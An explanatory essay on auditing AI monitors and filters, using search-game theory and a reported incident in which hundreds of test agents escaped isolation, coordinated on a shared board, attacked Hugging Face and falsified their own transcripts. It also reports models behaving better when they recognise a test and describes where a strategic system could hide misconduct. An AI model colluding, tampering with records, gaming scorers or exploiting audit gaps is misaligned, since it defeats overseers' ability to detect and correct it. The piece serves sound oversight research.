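An overseer can test a model on past cases whose answers are now known, even though nobody can list every possible hypothesis. Suppose a hospital takes 200 old cases with a confirmed diagnosis, gives the model only what doctors knew on the first day, and asks for three possible diagnoses. If the three include the confirmed diagnosis in 170 cases, recall is 85%, with a plausible range of 79% to 90%. The test covers only diagnoses that somebody eventually made, and any published cases may have been in the model's training data.

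For a new case, a doctor can write down her own list of diagnoses before she sees the model's, so that its suggestions can't narrow hers. She can then investigate any plausible diagnosis on her list that the model left out.

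## AI filters on the records that overseers of AI read

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, usually leave a record of what they considered and did. There are far too many of these records for people to read, so developers have other AI models read them and pick out what a person should see. The screening model is a filter, and it discards the records it doesn't flag.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that one advanced AI agent typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text it writes as it plans. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that such monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use in-house, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. It calls for independent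 evaluators to work inside the companies and test claims including that monitors cover every place where the company uses agents, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted.

The number of alerts doesn't show what share of problems a monitor catches. Suppose a company's agents produce a million records in a month. A monitor screens them all and flags 2,000, and staff read every flagged record and confirm 300 problems. If one in 1,000 of the unflagged records also contains a problem, the monitor missed 998 and its recall is 23%, even though the company can truthfully say that it screened all activity and that people reviewed every alert. A monitoring report therefore needs to include the result of a random check of unflagged records.

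Miss rates from staged tests depend heavily on how researchers prepare the test cases. In an experiment described in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), researchers told an agent to carry out harmful side tasks and counted how many a monitor missed. The same monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% across different preparations.

### How investigators chose what to read after a break-in

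In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. Three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains in detail how the reviewers chose their records.

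An agent's transcript, the log of its reasoning and actions, often contained many millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The investigators eventually received about 1,300 transcripts. Even if each had contained only two million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 65 working years to read them all.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. To see how much the search had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of them to agents in those transcripts. A more detailed search by OpenAI traced six. OpenAI then repeated the check with 2,000 random messages. About 300 were clearly about the attack, and it traced 25% of them. METR thinks the true share was slightly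 higher.

The first set contained only 25% to 30% of the attack's messages. The investigators could measure this because they had a second list, from the board, of what the agents had done. Without that list, they would have had 285 transcripts full of evidence and no way to tell that most of the attack's messages were missing.

OpenAI later ran a simple text search for the board's address and supplied the 1,196 transcripts it found, some of which were in the first set. This time METR traced 93 of 100 random messages from the board to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a likely author. This is a very good result for activity on the board, but the selection and the test both relied on the board, so they could both miss an agent that joined the attack only through another channel. METR found agents exchanging files elsewhere. It believes those channels carried a small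 minority of the communication, but it based this on scans of transcripts that OpenAI had mostly found through the board.

The investigators then needed a filter of their own, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, go through all the transcripts 12 times, looking for a different type of behaviour each time and rating what it found from 1 to 5. Other AI agents studied the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the flagged ones, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators themselves read excerpts, mostly ones the AI agents had picked out but also some random ones.

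This filter also missed cases. An early sweep for deception didn't catch that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts. A later sweep specifically for tampering found falsified entries in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and METR knew of several cases that it also missed. The results also depended on the definition used. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were about 50%.

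### When the target can choose where to hide

Ordinary misses have causes such as a blurred scan or an unusual phrase, which don't change in response to an audit. An AI system hiding something from its overseers, however, could put it where they look least. An agent could do this by choosing where to act, and a filter by choosing which records to leave unflagged.

Suppose a developer audits unflagged records from completed tasks every month, but never audits records from tasks that crashed. Over a year, it finds one problem per 1,000 audited records. The rate among crashed tasks may be similar if the filter's misses are accidental, but it could be far higher if an agent is exploiting the gap in the audits. In that case, the developer couldn't use the audited rate to estimate it.

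A random sample of the whole pile still gives a valid limit on the number of misses in it, however a system has arranged them, because the calculation depends on how the auditor chose the records and not on where the misses are. But the limit applies only to that pile, because a strategic system could behave differently next month. A deliberate omission might also involve only a single record, and to have a 95% chance of drawing it from a pile of 90,000, the auditor would have to read 85,500.

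Mathematicians study this kind of contest as a search game, in which a hider chooses where to hide a target and a searcher chooses where to look. In the version Lidbetter reviews, the hider puts the target in one of n identical boxes, and the searcher wants to find it in as few looks as possible.

Suppose first that a look in the right box always finds the target. If the searcher always opens the n boxes in the same order, a hider who knows the order will use the last box, and the searcher will need n looks. She can instead treat the boxes as a circle, start at a random one and work her way round. The target is then equally likely to be in the first box she opens, the second or any other, so she needs (n + 1)/2 looks on average wherever it is hidden. With ten boxes, that is 5.5 looks instead of 10. She can't guarantee a better average, because if the hider picks a box at random, every order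 takes 5.5 looks on average.

Now suppose that each look in the right box succeeds with probability q. After one empty look in every box, all the boxes are equally likely again, so she keeps going round. On average, she completes 1/q − 1 full rounds without success and then needs (n + 1)/2 looks in the round that succeeds. The total is

n × (1/q − 1) + (n + 1)/2 = n/q − (n − 1)/2

With a fixed order and the target in the last box, she would need n/q looks. For ten boxes, the averages are:

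| Chance that a look in the right box succeeds | Fixed order, target in last box | Random starting box |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 20 | 15.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 95.5 |

Randomising saves 4.5 looks in every row, which nearly halves the search when the searcher is reliable but makes little difference when she misses the target nine times out of ten. An unpredictable audit is therefore of little use if the reviewers can't recognise what they are looking for.

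A strategic hider can also reverse the advice about where to look first. Suppose an auditor has time to search only one of two places. If the target is in the place she searches, she has a 90% chance of finding it in the easy place and a 30% chance in the hard one. If the target is equally likely to be in either, she should search the easy place, where her overall chance of success is 45% instead of 15%. But a hider who expected that would always use the hard place, and she would never find the target.

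Suppose a searcher can check one of two places for a target, and the hider may guess her plan. If she checks the right place, she has a 30% chance of finding the target in the hard place and a 90% chance in the easy one. Her best plan is to check the hard place three times out of four. Her chance of finding the target is then 22.5% wherever it is hidden (0.75 × 0.3 in the hard place, 0.25 × 0.9 in the easy one), so the hider gains nothing by guessing her plan. An overseer who suspects deliberate omission should likewise spend more time on records that are hard to read, even if past audits found more problems per hour in the easy ones.

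### How far to trust the filter's suggestions

An auditor can still use the filter's judgments to decide where to look. In *Search Games with Predictions*, Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou (2024) study a searcher who has a tip about which boxes contain the target but doesn't know whether the tip is right. They compare her average search time if the tip is right with her average in the worst case.

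Suppose an item is hidden in one of ten boxes, a filter points to two of them, and a searcher always finds the item when she opens the right box. If she opens those two first and then the other eight, each group in random order, she needs 1.5 looks on average when the filter is right and 6.5 when it is wrong. If she ignores the filter and opens all ten in random order, she needs 5.5 on average in either case. Following the filter saves her four looks if it is right and adds one if it is wrong, so she will usually want to follow it.

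That trade-off depends on her eventually opening the other eight boxes. When she can search the right box and still miss the item, the fastest plan if the tip is correct is to keep searching the suggested boxes forever. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that if she has any chance of adopting this plan, her average search time in the worst case is infinite, because she might never look in the right box. An overseer who reads only flagged records is following the same plan. She can read those records first, but she needs to reserve some time for the rest.

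### Tests that a model recognises

An overseer can also test a monitoring system by seeding, but a strategic system may behave differently when it recognises a test. UK AISI examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The model may have considered this without changing its behaviour, so the 96% doesn't show how often the test results were misleading.

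Other evidence suggests that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour. Anthropic had a judge model score transcripts from automated behaviour tests of Mythos 5.2, using readings of the model's internal state. The judge concluded that in 43% of the transcripts the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed what the model did.

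peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured such a change in a small experiment. Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. When the instructions began by stating that the environment was measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but anyone who had tested Fable 5.2 only with the label would have seen about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without it.

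If the agent recognises a test and behaves well, the overseer will underestimate how often it misbehaves. She will also overestimate the filter's recall if the filter recognises planted records and flags them for that reason. Suppose a filter flags 70% of real problems, recognises 80% of the planted records, and flags 99% of those it recognises. It will flag 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 70% of the planted records, or about 93%. Planting thousands more would make her estimate more precise but no closer to the true 70%.

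More realistic tests reduce the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built simulated coding work that models could distinguish from real use little better than chance. Auditing real records avoids the problem because real records contain nothing artificial to recognise.

### What an audit has to guarantee

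A random audit can work against a strategic system only if the records are complete and unaltered. The developer should store them as the agents work, where neither the agents nor the filter can change or delete them, and keep the unflagged ones until the audit is over. METR worked from a copy of the message board that OpenAI made on 20 July. According to OpenAI, agents had by 19 July gained administrator access to the system that held the board. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

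Secure storage doesn't help if an entry was false when the system recorded it, as happened in the 96 transcripts. The developer therefore also needs a second record, such as a log of network traffic, made by equipment that the agents can't reach. Numbering the entries in sequence would reveal gaps. METR estimates that its transcripts are missing 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board, simply because the agents' working environments had reset.

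The auditor also has to choose records in a way the filter can't predict. She should wait until the filter has made its decisions, save and number the full list of unflagged records, and then draw numbers with dice or a random-number generator that no AI system under review can influence. Every record needs some chance of selection, including those from crashed tasks or in a damaged format. Reading every hundredth record isn't good enough, because anyone who knows the rule can tell which ones she will read.

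METR did not always keep AI out of its random sampling. The storage area that held the message board also contained about 18.8 million other entries. METR estimated what these were partly from a random sample selected by GPT-5.6 Sol. That sample may well have been fair, but about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and a person could have drawn the random numbers for the sample in minutes.

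Finally, reviewers should judge the original records without seeing the filter's decision or summary. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second AI agent to review the case, it said the first might have overstated the behaviour's seriousness, partly because other agents had approved it.

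Nobody can read whole transcripts of this length, so the auditor can draw individual actions at random and let reviewers open the surrounding text. Reviewers need that context, because METR found many messages and pieces of reasoning hard to interpret without it. Reviewing 300 actions at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours. The auditor will still miss behaviour that looks suspicious only when someone compares actions many hours apart.

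### Deliberate omission or ordinary error

There is little evidence so far that AI systems deliberately hide things from the people who oversee them. Souly and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their tampering was meant to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. This is only partly reassuring, because an AI filter is also an automated reader of transcripts.

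The mistakes METR caught in its own AI analysis look like ordinary errors. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying, though it isn't confident it would have noticed one. It also says it could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI help. 凤凰网科技 reports that UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

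A random audit of intact records measures both ordinary errors and strategic omissions, so an overseer can start without knowing which she faces. Drawing the sample herself and storing the records securely take little effort compared with the reading. Her suspicions matter more when she decides how to use any extra reading time. If she expects ordinary errors, she should concentrate on groups of records where earlier audits found many misses per hour. If she suspects strategic omissions, she should also check groups that earlier audits neglected.

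The pattern of misses may help an overseer judge whether a filter is hiding misconduct on purpose. Suppose she finds 200 records of agents breaking a rule and 200 equally complicated records of ordinary software faults. If the filter failed to flag 16 of the rule-breaking records and only four of the others, the difference is unlikely to be chance. But it wouldn't prove intent, since a filter that tends to accept an agent's own account of its actions would produce the same pattern.
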